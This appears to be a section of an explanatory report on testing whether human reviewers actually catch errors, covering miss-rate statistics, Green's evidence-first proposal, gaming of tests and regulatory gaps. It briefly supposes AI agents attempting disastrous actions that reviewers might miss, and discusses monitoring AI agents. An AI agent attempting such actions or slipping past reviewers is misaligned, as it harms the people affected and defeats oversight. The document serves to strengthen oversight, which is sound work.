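If reviewers miss none of n planted cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is about 3/n, because reviewers with a true miss rate of m would catch all n cases with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is close to 3/n. A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore consistent with missing up to 1% of such errors. To show a miss rate below one in 100,000, an inspector would need about 300,000 planted cases with no misses.

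This is a severe limit when one failure could be a disaster. Suppose a company's agents attempt 20 disastrous actions a year. If its reviewers caught 90 of 100 realistic planted ones, roughly one to four real ones could be expected to get through each year. If they caught all 300 in a larger test, the upper bound would be one every five years. Lowering that bound to one a century would require them to catch all 6,000 in a test of 6,000. The inspector would also need another source for the figure of 20, because the test doesn't measure how often the agents attempt such actions.

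A clean record in real use is even weaker evidence. Even if disasters happened three times a year on average, about one year in 20 would pass without any, so a company with none in its first year can't rule out that rate. No practical test of human reviewers can give enough confidence about the rarest and worst actions. For those, the inspector should ask what would stop the action if the reviewer approved it, such as a spending cap or an account without permission to delete.

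### Green's proposal to require evidence first

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and court rulings, and concluded that they took effective human oversight for granted. He proposes that public agencies should have to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it, and that it should be presumed not to work until they do.

The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police, because better oversight wouldn't make them just. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on human discretion and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

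If people are to work with the algorithm, its developers would then run experiments. They would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal basic problems quickly, then repeat the tests with the professionals who would use the system. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and staff could do the oversight expected of them. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring staff afterwards, for example by checking whether they overrule the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

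Finally, the agency would publish its evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. An agency with no evidence that its staff could catch the algorithm's errors could hardly blame them for missing one. Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies just as well to a bank that cites its loan officers as a safeguard. The main weakness is that a laboratory result may not last, because professionals' habits change once they use a system every day. The monitoring plan is therefore probably as important as the experiments.

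### Cost, familiarity and gaming

Testing takes reviewers away from real work. Short requests take little time, since 100 planted cases at 30 seconds each take 50 minutes. If each case takes 10.8 minutes, as in the silent-defect experiment described earlier, 100 cases take 18 hours. An inspector can reduce the time each reviewer spends by measuring the team instead of each person, because 100 cases spread over 50 reviewers is only two each. The results would be enough to judge the company's arrangement, but not to discipline any individual reviewer.

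Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases. The rise in airport catch rates over four years may partly reflect familiarity with the images, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate this from real improvement. They recommend replacing the easiest images as the average catch rate approaches 90%. Covert tests provide a separate check. They also guard against the more dangerous habit of assuming that a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing, which screeners may develop if they only ever see planted threats. A reviewer of AI agents could similarly dismiss a real attack as another test.

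The hardest problem is that companies will optimise for whatever the inspector measures. A bank that had to reach 90% could plant only obvious errors, coach its officers on them, or tell officers to reject anything doubtful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and protect their criteria from gaming. For planted cases, the inspector should therefore write the cases, keep them secret, choose the shifts and count false refusals. A company could still improve its score by training its officers to look for errors, which is what the test is meant to encourage.

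### Whether anyone requires such tests

Aviation regulators in many countries test whether human oversight works. The EU's aviation security rules, in the version published by the Government of Gibraltar, include a chapter on threat image projection.

As of late 2026, no regulator, technical standard or audit scheme appears to require planted-case tests of the people who oversee AI systems. In 2021, Green found no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before use. A national authority could ask a company for results from such tests as evidence of the effective oversight the AI Act requires, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the company to have any.

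AESIA's "forced error mode" comes closest to such a test, but it is only a recommendation. AESIA advises deployers to use it before a system goes live and when training staff, and only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. However, people who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual. Airports can safely plant threats during live work because the threats exist only on the screen. A bank could do the same if it kept fictional loan applications separate from the software that sends letters and pays out loans.
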